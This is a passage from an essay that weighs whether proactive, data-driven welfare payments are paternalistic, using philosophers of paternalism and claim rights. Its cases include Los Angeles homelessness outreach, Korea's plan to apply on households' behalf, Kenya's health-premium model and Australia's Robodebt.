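| Child allowance paid when parents register a birth | No | No | Only if it is meant to help parents whom the state thinks manage badly |
| Cold call offering money to someone predicted to lose their home | No | No, if the person makes the decision | Only if the county doubts the person's judgement |
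| Food voucher instead of cash | Only if the person had a claim to cash | Yes, if the agency thinks it knows better how to spend the money | Yes, if the agency expects the person to spend cash badly |
| Requested service refused because a model recommends another | Only if the person had a right to the service | Yes, if the office thinks it knows better what the person needs | Yes, if the office doubts the person's choice |
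| Officials apply for a Korean household without consent | Possibly, if the aim is only to help the adult who refused | Yes, if they take over a competent adult's own decision | Yes, if they distrust a competent adult's decision about their own good |

The child allowance is the easiest case, because the law already grants the money and much of its purpose is to help the child. Even so, under Quong's definition, whether paying it automatically is paternalistic depends on why the government stopped requiring a form. The payment is mildly paternalistic if the government thinks parents can't manage their own affairs and wants to help them for their own sake, but not if it just thinks forms waste everyone's time. This gives a lot of weight to the government's opinion of parents, which few parents would care about.

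Escanuela was free to hang up on the Los Angeles call, and the county had predicted only that she might lose her home, which can happen to people who make good decisions. The caseworker who comes with the money is a little harder to assess. Quong would have no objection if the county provided one because landlords are difficult to negotiate with, but would object if the county thought people would waste the money without supervision.

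### A voucher instead of cash

Suppose an agency can give a family either $100 in cash or a voucher for $100 of food. One family already spends $150 a month on food. Using the voucher for part of its usual shopping frees $100 for something else, so the voucher is worth as much to it as cash. Another family has a broken boiler and would spend only $60 on food even with the cash. The voucher leaves it with $40 more food than it wants and $40 less for the boiler.

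Only the second family has lost any real choice. But if the agency chose vouchers because it thinks poor people spend cash badly, it has made the same judgement about both families. Under Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions, a voucher can therefore count as paternalistic even if it doesn't change what the first family buys. This seems right to critics of vouchers who care about respect, but excessive to anyone who cares only about what people end up with.

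A voucher gives the family more options than no help at all but fewer than cash, so whether it interferes with their choices depends on which of these it is compared with. Quong raises a similar problem about state subsidies for worthwhile activities. As Billingham explains, the state takes money that citizens could have spent as they liked and returns it as a discount on something the state approves of. Quong asks why adults who already have a fair share of resources would need this.

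That argument assumes that the citizens had a just claim to the money. A defender of the philosopher Joseph Raz can reply that we owe one another an adequate range of valuable options, and that the taxes pay for what we owe. The dispute over vouchers is about what others owe the poor family. If the family has a right to a fair share of income, the voucher puts conditions on money that already belongs to it. If others owe the family only protection from hunger, food is enough, and the agency has taken no more from the family than Rob took from Fatima.

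An agency may also have reasons for vouchers that do not involve distrust. Voters may be willing to fund only food, or the local shops may be so empty that a sack of rice is more useful than money. Quong also accepts subsidies for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everybody chooses sensibly, but this does little to justify food vouchers because food is an ordinary private good. To test for distrust, we can ask whether the agency would still choose vouchers if it were sure that the family would spend cash well.

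### A request that loses to a forecast

When a tenant asks for help with rent arrears and is offered a budgeting course instead, whether the offer is paternalistic depends on whether the office would still refuse to pay the arrears if it had enough money for everyone. If it would still refuse, it is putting its judgement in place of the tenant's. If it would pay, it is rationing. It may be treating the tenant unfairly by giving the last grant to someone who would gain more, but it is not refusing for the tenant's own good.

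Dworkin's definition seems too narrow. A tenant with no legal right to the grant is in much the same position as Fatima, so the refusal may not count as interference. But Fatima can take a bus, while a tenant facing eviction may have no other way to pay the rent.

The office has no authority over the tenant's choice, however accurate its model is. Quong illustrates this with an example. You might make better choices about your evenings if you always obeyed your aunt, such as learning chess instead of watching sitcom reruns, but she still has no authority over how you spend them. Similarly, the model's forecast is a good reason to tell the tenant about the course, but the tenant can still ask for the rent after hearing it.

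It also matters whether the office and the applicant want the same thing. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct only a person's choice of means, from strong paternalists, who would also correct the person's goals. If the tenant wants to keep the flat and the course is the better way to keep it, a weak paternalist could support the substitution. A father who asks for money for his mother's funeral and gets a new roof has not made a mistake about means. The roof may improve his health or his living standard, but he was not trying to achieve either.

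### Applying for Korean families without their consent

South Korean officials can currently apply for benefits without a person's consent only in exceptional cases, such as when the person is mentally incapacitated. Officials often can't help someone who refuses "without a clear reason", even in a serious crisis, according to asiae.co.kr. The May 2026 plan would let them apply for any household in urgent need that includes a minor or a person with a developmental disability.

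Some households can't be expected to ask for help. Yoon (2026), in *Man's death goes unnoticed for days in family with severe intellectual disabilities*, reported that a man in his twenties had been dead in his Seoul home for several days before anyone outside found out, because the relatives who lived with him had not recognised that he had died. Such a family's silence is not evidence of what it wants. Quong thinks paternalism towards people with very serious mental disabilities can be perfectly appropriate, Shiffrin would not call intervening in such cases paternalistic, and Feinberg's soft paternalist could also support it.

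But the plan covers many other people. The current exception depends on whether a particular person can decide, while the new one would depend on who lives in the household. The father of a ten-year-old may be able to decide, and so may the sister of a man with a developmental disability and, in many cases, the man himself.

Protecting children gives the state a reason to overrule parents who refuse help, and this reason isn't paternalistic towards the parents. A father who turns down money for food may be harming his child as well as himself. The reason applies only if the benefit is likely to reach the child, and it doesn't support overruling an adult with a mild disability who lives alone and has refused help.

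A person who refuses without giving a clear reason may still have one. Some Koreans end up with less money if they take the basic pension, and others may not want officials looking into their lives. Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a competent adult has to justify it, but a rule that overrides unexplained refusals requires the adult to justify refusing.

The plan also offers rewards, such as bonus payments, to officials and local governments that actively apply on behalf of at-risk households, and it protects officials from having to recover overpayments. These measures make sense if officials have been too timid, but they also give officials a reason to decide that a refusal isn't clear enough.

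The bonuses are a problem for definitions that rely on motives. An official who applies only to earn a bonus isn't trying to benefit the family, so the act isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's or Quong's definition. Yet the family loses the same decision whatever the official's motive. For a public programme, it seems better to look at the reasons the ministry gives for the rule than at each official's motives. This approach also works for a predictive model, which has no motives.

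### The case against acting first

A critic could argue that all proactive allocation is paternalistic, including the cases that look harmless:

1. Competent adults have the right to decide whether to seek help for themselves, and what kind.
2. People who have not asked for help have not authorised anyone to act for their good.
3. An institution that acts first puts its own estimate of what is good for them in place of their decision.
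4. It does this because it expects them to do worse if left alone. If it trusted them to claim whatever was worth claiming, it would wait.
5. Acting for competent adults' good in this way, without their authority, is paternalistic and presumptively wrong.

Groll's account of rights supports the first and last steps. Groll argues that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's own good, and that anyone else needs authorisation to do so.

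Groll argues that this doesn't rule out birthday presents, because authorisation is often implicit. Someone who gives to Oxfam assumes that the recipients want the help, and would reconsider on learning that they didn't. The second step therefore fails when an institution has good reason to think its help is welcome and would stop if told otherwise. An institution can reasonably assume that a child allowance is welcome, but it has less reason to assume this about regular visits from a social worker.

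The third step looks weak when people can decline. A phone call offering money, for example, leaves the decision with the person who answers. The critic can reply that declining is harder than it looks, especially when help arrives by default. According to the encyclopedia entry, automatic enrolment in pension plans raises saving even though employees can easily leave, because people tend to stay with what is already in place. Telling them about the default may not change this. In a study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people want what they are getting.

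However, requiring a claim also sets a default of receiving nothing, and inertia keeps people there too. Some people will never make a decision under either arrangement, so it seems reasonable to choose the default whose mistakes are easier to undo. A parent can return an unwanted allowance if the agency makes this simple, but cannot undo an unwanted home visit.

Repeated contact, like the weekly calls in Los Angeles, can also turn an offer into pressure. A caller who phones a fourth time after someone has said no is trying to change that person's decision, whereas someone who has never answered has yet to make one. The caller also represents a county that holds arrest and probation records, which could make some people nervous about refusing.

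The fourth step assumes that the institution has a low opinion of the people it helps, but the institution may only want them to get what the law already grants them. Korea has thousands of welfare programmes, so doubting that someone will find the right one hardly insults them. Quong's definition doesn't apply if the government helps because its own system is too complicated.

The critic has a better point about predictions, because a model scores a person by what happened to other people with similar records. Most people on the Los Angeles list would have kept their homes without a call, and one of them may already have arranged to move in with her sister. Her score is enough reason to phone her, but it gives the caller no reason to disbelieve her when she explains. A judgement based on a group is less well founded once the person has supplied facts the model didn't have. The critic's point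 therefore doesn't depend on the claim, which some philosophers doubt, that acting on a well-founded judgement about a person can be wrong just because the judgement is unflattering.

### When a refusal rests on a mistake

Some people refuse help because they have misunderstood the offer. Someone who hangs up on Los Angeles County because she thinks the call is a scam has not really turned down $6,000, much as Mill's pedestrian has not chosen to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would let the county send a letter or ask a caseworker she already trusts to explain. If she understands the offer and still says no, the county has to stop.

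An agency risks treating every refusal as proof of a misunderstanding. It can guard against this by deciding beforehand what people need to know, such as who is offering the help, what it involves and whether taking it would affect their other benefits. A person who knows these things and refuses has made an informed choice, even if the agency thinks it is a bad one.

The nurse could do something similar by telling the widow that her cough is treatable and asking again. The widow may have thought that everyone her age coughs. If she still doesn't want an examination, only a hard paternalist would insist on one.

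### Where each account draws the line

On Dworkin's account, an agency can avoid paternalism by leaving people the options they already had or by getting their consent. For example, it could let a family choose between a voucher and cash. People can also consent in advance. Korea could ask members of its welfare membership scheme whether officials may apply on their behalf if they later become unable to decide. The encyclopedia entry also discusses a weaker substitute for consent, based on what people would reasonably agree to if they were well informed. That may justify emergency help for someone who can't answer, but it is a poor reason to overrule someone who has just answered.

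In Shiffrin's account, whether help is paternalistic depends on whose decision it is. A welfare office may decide how to divide its budget and how to protect a child, but not which of a competent tenant's problems matters most. Under the Korean plan, officials would need to explain the decision in a way the particular adult could follow and then establish that the person still could not make it, rather than rely on a disability register.

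For Quong, a choice between cash and a voucher might still be paternalistic if the agency added the voucher to steer people it considered irresponsible. A voucher with no cash alternative might be fine if the shops were empty. Quong also thinks strong reasons can defeat the presumption against paternalism, so an agency could admit it was being paternalistic and argue that the danger justified it. Feinberg would first ask whether the person had chosen the danger knowingly and voluntarily.

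For public agencies, Shiffrin's question about whose decision it was seems the most useful place to start. An official's private opinion of a tenant is hard to establish, but if the tenant asked for rent money and got a budgeting course, the case file should show it.

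## What do people lose when they no longer make a claim?

Few people would call automatic child benefit paternalistic, but parents might still lose something when they no longer have to claim it. They no longer demand money that they are legally owed, and they may never learn that they were owed it.

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) argued that being able to make claims is part of self-respect. He imagined Nowheresville, a world where people are as kind as human nature allows but have no rights. They have duties, but not to each other. Drivers must stop at red lights, for example, but they owe this to the law, so a person hit by a car has no grievance against the driver. Masters usually reward good servants, who are grateful for a reward but don't feel wronged if they get none. People marry and sign contracts, but they owe the resulting obligations to God or a ruler. Feinberg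 compared this to a small boy who kicks his brother and will gladly apologise to their father but not to his brother.

Nobody in Feinberg's imagined Nowheresville can demand something as their due. Feinberg thinks this is what is wrong with the place, however well its people live. He writes that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims".

One objection, from course notes at Pomona College, is that people in Nowheresville could still criticise anyone who mistreated them, which might be enough for self-respect. After all, a claim is no more able than a criticism to keep a neighbour's rubbish out of your yard by itself.

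That may be right about neighbours, but a benefits office has to make a decision when a parent files a claim. It doesn't have to when a parent merely calls it mean, because that only expresses an opinion. Feinberg drew a similar distinction between claiming *that* something is so and making a claim *to* something. Anyone can claim that Smith owes Jones five dollars, but only Jones, or someone acting for Jones, can claim the money, and doing so can have legal consequences.

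### The power to claim and the need to use it

Feinberg also described *having* a claim, which means being in a position to make one. People can have a claim without making it, or even knowing about it. So automatic payment need not take anything away from them. A creditor whose debtor pays on time never has to demand the money, and workers whose wages arrive every month are no less dignified than workers who must queue and ask for them.

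The loss that matters most is the ability to demand the money when it doesn't come. Parents in Norway still have that ability, because they can apply if the automatic system skips them. If Norway abolished the form and relied on the register alone, the parents of a child born abroad might be entitled to the money but have no way to get it. Feinberg called a right very "imperfect" if nobody could claim it.

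Less reassuringly, Feinberg also wrote that claiming gives rights their special moral significance. People who have never had to claim may not know the rules, or that the money is theirs by right. The letter that credited the president with Americans' insurance payments made the money look rather like a master's gift in Nowheresville. A letter that named the law and explained how to demand a missing payment would avoid most of these problems and cost no more to post.

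Asking for help is also not always claiming it:

| | The law owes the money | The institution chooses whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| **The person starts** | A parent claims child benefit | A tenant asks for a discretionary grant |
| **The institution starts** | Norway pays after a birth | Los Angeles County phones people on its list |

The tenant is asking for a favour and would lose no right if the application form were dropped. Feinberg's account of charity fits the Los Angeles programme well. A duty of charity requires us to give to some of the many people who qualify, but none of them can demand our contribution. Likewise, nobody in Los Angeles can demand a call from the programme.

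Feinberg's argument therefore counts more against discretionary help than against automatic payment. Giving people in Los Angeles a form would not solve the problem, because they would still have no entitlement. But Feinberg thought an unmet need gives a person a kind of claim against the world, even if nobody in particular has a duty to meet it yet. This is a reason to make some discretionary help a legal right, though a government can do that only if it has the money.

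### Having to prove that you have failed

Claiming benefits can be a way of standing up for oneself, but it can also be humiliating. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) quotes at length from a 1998 essay in which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff imagined someone who can't find work although jobs are plentiful. To get benefits, this person has to make "a convincing case that one is a failure". Wolff called this a shameful revelation and thought it would hurt even in a society of committed egalitarians, which gave him a reason to prefer unconditional benefits. Stigma may also stop people from claiming, but Wolff's objection applies even to those who claim and receive the full amount.

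Firth replies that people feel ashamed only if they think they lack a quality they need to have value as a person. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not think their value depended on how much employers would pay for their talents. They could tell an official they had few marketable skills much as people tell an optician they can't read the bottom line of the chart.

This seems right about the ideal society, which is all Firth sets out to defend, but people who use actual benefit offices often do judge themselves by their jobs. Firth also sets aside two of Wolff's other complaints, that having to justify yourself repeatedly can feel like being distrusted and that officials often treat claimants rudely. Neither depends on shame about one's talents, and automatic payment would spare people both.

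*What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) argues against the theory that justice means compensating people for bad luck, including being born with little talent or an unattractive face. Anderson imagines compensation cheques arriving with letters from a "State Equality Board". In one letter, the board tells untalented people that they have little to offer, so more productive citizens will share what they have made with them.

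The letters are insulting because of the reason they give for the aid. Anderson distinguishes compassion, which is a response to someone's suffering, from pity, which involves comparing that person with oneself and judging them inferior. Anderson adds that making people display their inferiority to get help reduces them to grovelling. Citizens should instead make claims on one another as equals.

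Anderson and Feinberg both want people to receive help as something due to them. But a strict means test can make people humiliate themselves to claim it. Automatic child benefit avoids this because parents don't have to prove that they have failed at anything. They can still demand the money if it doesn't arrive. A payment for people who are badly off is harder to get right, because somebody has to establish that they are badly off.

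### A judgement that people never see

A model can spare Wolff's jobseeker from arguing that he is a failure, but only by producing that argument in his place. Sweden's Prepare and Match programme does something like this. It went national in 2021 and offers jobseekers training or guidance from a provider they choose. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, admission depends largely on an AI system's output. The caseworker sees a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors behind it.

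Swedish jobseekers at least discuss enrolment with the caseworker and get a letter with the decision, whereas people in the comparison group of the Los Angeles trial never learn how a model has classified them.

Anderson thinks the board would not solve the problem by investigating people discreetly, hiding its reasoning behind euphemisms and leaving out the letters, because self-respecting citizens would reject principles that treat them as inferior "even if the principles are kept secret". Suppose Los Angeles sent everyone on its list an honest letter: "Your arrests and your visits to the mental health clinic make us think you will lose your home." Many people would be offended. Not sending the letter spares their feelings, but the county has still drawn the same conclusion about them.

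However, not every score expresses pity. Anderson objects to aid given to people because they are supposedly inferior, but someone can be at risk of eviction because the rent went up. A forecast that a person will lose their home can be a reason for ordinary compassion. A forecast that they will waste money, or that no employer will ever want them, is much closer to the letters Anderson imagines. One rough test is whether an official could read the reason out to the person without embarrassment.

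Making a request also gives people some control over how the institution describes them. Anderson notes that most members of the Deaf community do not regard deafness as a grievous defect. A deaf woman who asks for an interpreter at a hospital is asking for a practical service. If a system finds her in a register and enrols her in a programme for the disadvantaged, she may get the same interpreter, but also a label she rejects.

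### Learning and taking part through an application

Some Korean researchers defend applications for different reasons. Lee, who also values the application as a legal record, argues that people come to understand a benefit by applying for it, and that applying lets citizens take part in administration. Korea's Administrative Procedures Act names citizens' participation among its aims. Lee hopes that people who know the programmes and have applied for them will go on to contribute to welfare policy.

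There is little evidence that applying for a benefit helps people understand it or use it as intended. Lee says that people who do not understand a benefit's purpose are more likely to use it for something else, and cites a study which found that high-income families spent more on childcare centres after Korea made childcare free for everyone. This doesn't show that those families misunderstood the policy, or that filling in a form would have changed their spending. A second study found that people who understood a policy poorly were more likely to think it had failed. This is only a correlation, and a leaflet might improve people's understanding as much as an application would.

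Lee acknowledges that there has been little research on the drawbacks of automatic payment, and cites a master's thesis based on interviews with 14 Swedish jobseekers. Lee concludes from the thesis that automated systems can weaken people's sense of agency and leave them feeling alienated by removing human contact and the chance to participate. Lee credits the thesis, *Constrained self-determination and self-development*, to Hansson, but Lund University lists Drozd (2025) as its author.

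Drozd interviewed people whose applications for jobs and welfare support were handled partly by computers, so the interviews don't show how people feel when money arrives without a form. Drozd also set out to find unjust constraints on jobseekers, and 14 interviews can show what such constraints feel like but not how common they are. Larger studies may take a while, since Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino (2025) observe in *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled* that researchers studying automated welfare decisions have paid less attention to clients than to the organisations that serve them.

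Most applications also seem to involve little participation. An Indonesian who travelled to a registration site and answered questions about a motorbike had no say in the programme's purpose. Residents who ranked their neighbours at village meetings did have a say, and they complained less about the result. If participation is the aim, a meeting about the rules would probably achieve more of it than a form.

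Applying gives people a valuable chance to describe their own situation. In 2022, Serbia introduced a "social card" registry that builds a profile of each person from government databases. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, summarise Amnesty International's finding that the registry harmed marginalised people, whose records were often out of date. Social workers were supposed to review the profiles, but this did not prevent the harm. Someone who lives on odd jobs can explain that last month's work has dried up, but only if the process includes a step where someone asks them.

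### Searching everyone to find a few

When the state looks for people in need instead of waiting for them to apply, it has to look into many more people's lives. In Los Angeles, by rough arithmetic, the model scores about 37 people for each one it correctly lists as about to become homeless. Lee expects that without applications, Korea would have to repeatedly collect information on the whole population for some programmes. Lee also warns that passing on people's income data may be illegal unless they consent or a law permits it.

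Applications also intrude on privacy. A means test can require people to hand over bank statements and medical records, and to keep reporting changes for as long as the payments last. They agree to this, but only in the sense that refusing means going without the money. The choice between applications and a proactive search is partly about who bears the intrusion. Applications intrude heavily on the people who ask, while a search intrudes less on each person but affects everybody, including people who will never need help.

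In November 2024 Korea extended to the whole country a system in which an AI phones households that the government's data search has flagged as at risk. Chang and colleagues report that residents first get a text message about the call. The AI then asks about their circumstances and passes the answers to local officials, who use them to prepare for longer interviews and home visits. The government can therefore search a household's records and have a machine call it without the household having asked for anything.

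Signing up for a service doesn't guarantee proper consent. Clova Care Call, run by the Korean internet company Naver, phones people about their health and meals, and uses information from earlier calls. Its consent form combines permission to use health information for the calls with permission to use it for training Naver's AI, so anyone who refuses the second gets no calls. Chang and colleagues think this may break Korean privacy law, which bars providers from denying someone a service for declining an unnecessary use of their data. They also worry that many older people sign without understanding what they are agreeing to.

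#### From water bills to fraud investigations

Data that can show that someone needs help can also put them under suspicion. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes how, by the mid-2000s, the Netherlands was using household water records to look for benefit fraud. An automated system compared each home's water use with the number of people who said they lived there. A claimant who was registered as living alone but used enough water for two might have an undeclared partner, or might just use more water than most people.

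Korea plans to use similar records for the opposite purpose, by searching for sudden changes in utility use. If a home's water use drops sharply, the resident may be ill, or may have moved out while still collecting benefits. The meter reading is the same in both cases, and the agency decides whether to send a social worker or an investigator.

In Korea, unpaid electricity bills can already flag a household as needing help, and the national electricity company uses AI to find households that are wrongly getting a discount. Chang and colleagues do not report that the two systems share data, but connecting them would not be difficult.

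Welfare surveillance can benefit poor people, as the Los Angeles list has by bringing several thousand dollars each to hundreds of people. Some critics distrust it entirely. Zajko quotes the scholar Maki, who thinks that, given how governments have treated the poor, it is "highly unlikely to actually benefit them". That goes too far as a general rule, but the Dutch example is a good reason to set legal limits before linking the records. The Dutch outreach bill would ban using its data in fraud investigations, but a later parliament could lift the ban, so it would be safer still to delete the linked data on people who turn out not to need help.

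### What claimants think of AI decisions

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) point out in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* that fear of a false fraud accusation may keep people from applying for benefits. They surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide benefit claims.

In the first of three studies, 987 Americans imagined an application that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster, but the share of people wrongly rejected would be 5 to 30 percentage points higher. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second study put similar choices to 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

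| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections that people would trade for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

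The British participants could earn a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group, but non-claimants still misjudged claimants. Dong and colleagues found no good evidence that people guessed better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits in the past. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

These gaps are fairly small on a 100-point scale, so many claimants must have liked the AI more than many non-claimants did. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, which may help explain the difference. They gave slightly less weight to accuracy too, so a greater fear of mistakes does not seem to explain their reluctance. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants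 don't recognise.

Survey participants weighed speed against wrongful rejections, but everyone in the scenarios had applied, so the results don't cover help that nobody had requested. Someone who would hate a computer rejecting their claim might be delighted if it paid them without one, or might find it sinister that the government knew they were short of money. Philosophers, and officials who have never claimed a benefit, should be wary of guessing how people would react. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) mentions follow-up work in Denmark that will ask vulnerable people about a broader range of public decisions. That would be a good opportunity to ask them whether they would miss making a claim.

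## Who answers for a mistaken inference?

An application form leaves a record. When a parent applies for child benefit on 3 March, the office has to make a decision, and the parent can prove how long it has taken. The application date also often determines when payments should start. If the office says no, it normally has to give a reason, and the parent can appeal.

Lee describes applying as the formal act by which people ask an authority to decide whether they qualify and to give effect to their rights. When there is an application on file, it is fairly easy to check whether the office acted on it and who is responsible for an omission, a delay or a wrong payment. Lee thinks that if Korea dropped applications while its data are in their present state, it could become unclear who is responsible for such failures.

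People on the wrong end of a mistake can be in very different positions:

| Person | What they find out | What they can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant whom an office refuses | The refusal, and usually the reason | The refusal |
| Recipient whose payments stop | That the money has stopped | The decision to stop it |
| Kenyan household with too high a premium | The amount, but not how the authority calculated it | The amount |
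| Person whom a model never flags | Nothing | Nothing, unless they hear of the programme some other way |

The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare Funders' Briefing* (2025) describes a Serbian woman, Mirjana, who lost her social assistance almost overnight because Serbia's social card registry treated a donation as income. A human rights organisation had put about €170 into her bank account to help pay for her daughter's funeral. She faced a long fight to get her assistance back, but she could fight because she knew it had stopped. If the same error had kept her off a list of people to contact, she would probably never have known.

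### Mistakes that nobody reports

In the invented district used earlier, a formula fills 200 places and misses 90 of the poorest 200 households. Suppose all 90 apply, the office refuses them, and one in five appeals. The office receives 18 appeals. Now suppose the office picks the recipients without taking applications and contacts nobody else. Perhaps one in ten of the 90 learns that the programme exists, and one in five of those complains, which makes about two complaints. The formula makes the same mistakes in both cases, but anyone judging by the number of complaints would think it was far more accurate in the second.

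Complaints are more informative where neighbours can see who got the money, as in the Indonesian villages that protested against the official lists. A phone call from Los Angeles County is private, so people who don't get one can't compare themselves with those who do.

David Khaoya, who worked on the Kenyan model, expected overcharged people to appeal and undercharged people to keep quiet. When help is unrequested, people keep quiet about both kinds of mistake, because those wrongly paid have little reason to report it and those wrongly left out don't know. An auditor can still find people who were wrongly paid by checking the files of everyone who was paid, but there may be no files on the people who were left out.

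To find them, an agency has to look at people it did not select. In the invented district, it could choose 200 of the 800 unselected households at random and interview them in detail about what they consume. On average, 22 or 23 would be among the poorest 200. Scaling up to all 800 gives an estimate of 90 missed households, with a margin of error of about 30. Since the formula found 110 of the intended households, the exclusion error is probably between 35 and 52 percent. That range is wide, but counting only the two complaints would have given an error of 1 percent.

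The sample has to be random, because checking only households near the cut-off, or only those that complain, would miss the ones the formula got most wrong. A larger sample could also show whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as the poor Kenyan households with electricity. An agency that has set a tolerated exclusion rate in advance needs an audit like this to find out whether it is staying within that rate.

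Later events sometimes reveal mistakes that an auditor would otherwise have to find. The California Policy Lab learned from later county records that its list had left out about three-fifths of the people who became homeless. But those records don't include someone who loses a flat, sleeps in a car and never uses a county service.

### What Kenya's government knew before the launch

Kenyans at least receive a bill for their health insurance, and the government published the formula behind it in the official gazette in March 2024. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told Africa Uncensored that the formula might as well have been in ancient Egyptian. The published text was not much use because it referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators", without listing them.

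The consultancy IDinsight examined the system for the Social Health Authority and finished its report at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey behind the model included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that several economic shocks had made the data out of date. It wrote that without new data, the system was highly likely to miscalculate what people should pay.

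They had no new national data, and they estimated that their adjustments would improve predictions for low-income households by only 7 percent. They would not guarantee that the model would be better overall and could not give figures for its accuracy. They therefore recommended managing the risks in the short term, including by giving Kenyans a way to contest unfair predictions.

One source told Africa Uncensored that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had warned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly, and that some people in the health ministry had resisted it. An engineer who worked on the model said the government had asked whether it could be made to bring in more money. Both sources are unnamed, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the consultants' written report.

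The report doesn't show that officials wanted to overcharge the poor. The old insurance fund was deep in debt, and nobody had a better model ready. But the government can't reasonably call the overcharging a surprise. An official who launches a system after a warning like this is more responsible for the harm than one whose system fails in a way nobody predicted.

#### The formula without its weights

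In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the exact formula, variables and weights. Lighthouse Reports says the authority would not acknowledge the request, so the journalists complained to Kenya's Ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond. In November, more than a year after the launch, it sent a ten-page document with the formula and the list of variables, but not the weights.

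The weights matter to anyone who wants to challenge a bill. With only the list, a family can check whether the authority has recorded its roof correctly, but not how much the roof or the radio adds to the premium. So it can't tell whether a wrong answer on the form or the formula itself made its bill too high. The journalists could estimate the weights because they had the survey and knew how to run a regression, but few farmers in Murang'a could be expected to do the same.

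It was also unclear which model was being used to set the bills. IDinsight had delivered code for a revised version before the launch, but the authority's reply described the original. Neither the authority nor Safaricom, the telecoms company that shared the job of deploying the revised version, would tell the reporters whether it had ever been used. The ministry, the authority, the phone company and the outside consultants can each blame another. Lishenga calls the model a great tool for "helping the government run away from responsibility".

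Spain offers a more hopeful precedent. The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to review applications for help with energy bills, and the campaign group Civio found errors that led BOSCO to reject some eligible people. Civio spent six years investigating the software and asked for its source code. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour, the European AI & Society Fund reports. Civio could find the errors partly because people had applied and been refused, but source code alone would not reveal who had been left off an outreach list.

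### Who pays when the state has paid too much

Automatic payment produces a second kind of mistake, which people do eventually hear about. Suppose an agency pays a Korean family 300,000 won a month because its records show no earnings. Ten months later, updated tax data show that the mother had found a job just before the payments began. The family now owes 3 million won, which it has spent on food.

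The office never asked the mother about work, as it would have done if the family had applied. The overpayment would then have happened only if she had answered falsely, which would have been her fault. Lee objects to "pay first, settle later" for means-tested benefits because it risks making recipients responsible for administrative errors. Returning the money, as South Korea's president proposed, may be harmless for someone with savings, but a family that qualified on paper because it was nearly poor would find it hard to repay ten months of benefit at once.

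The Korean plan of May 2026 protects officials from having to recover overpayments when they apply on a family's behalf without its consent, but asiae.co.kr mentions no similar protection for the family. If nobody has to recover the money, the family may well keep it, but that doesn't give the family a right to keep it, and another official could still demand repayment.

A fairer rule would let the state recover an overpayment only if the recipient caused it or could easily have noticed it. But the state would then bear most of the cost of its own mistakes, so it might pay automatically only where its records were nearly certain. Norway already does this, so nearly a third of its recipients had to apply. Protecting people from debt can therefore mean that more of them have to fill in forms, though that seems less of a burden than an unexpected bill.

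Applying doesn't by itself protect people from such debts. Dutch parents apply for childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance based on estimates and settles later. From 2013 the authority looked for suspicious applications with an algorithm that classed anyone who was not a Dutch national as a higher risk. According to the European AI & Society Fund, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, leaving some in debt or evicted from their homes.

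### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme inferred people's earnings to decide who owed money. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the government suspected an overpayment.

This example uses invented amounts. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

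| In each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual | Inferred by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Her total debt is A$5,850, although she did nothing wrong and received the right amount. Averaging fails for people with irregular work, much as a proxy means test fails for families that suffer a sudden misfortune. It works for people with steady wages, but they are the least likely to need benefits for part of the year.

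The government then asked people to prove the inference wrong. Normally, whoever claims that a debt exists has to prove it. Under Robodebt, people had to find payslips from years before, perhaps from an employer that had closed, and if they didn't reply, the government could treat the average as fact. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that debts based only on the average were unlawful. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that by then it had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice been chased for more than A$14,000.

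The government is still paying compensation. The first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. After an appeal, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Legal and administrative costs bring the total to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment should be roughly A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who ask for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

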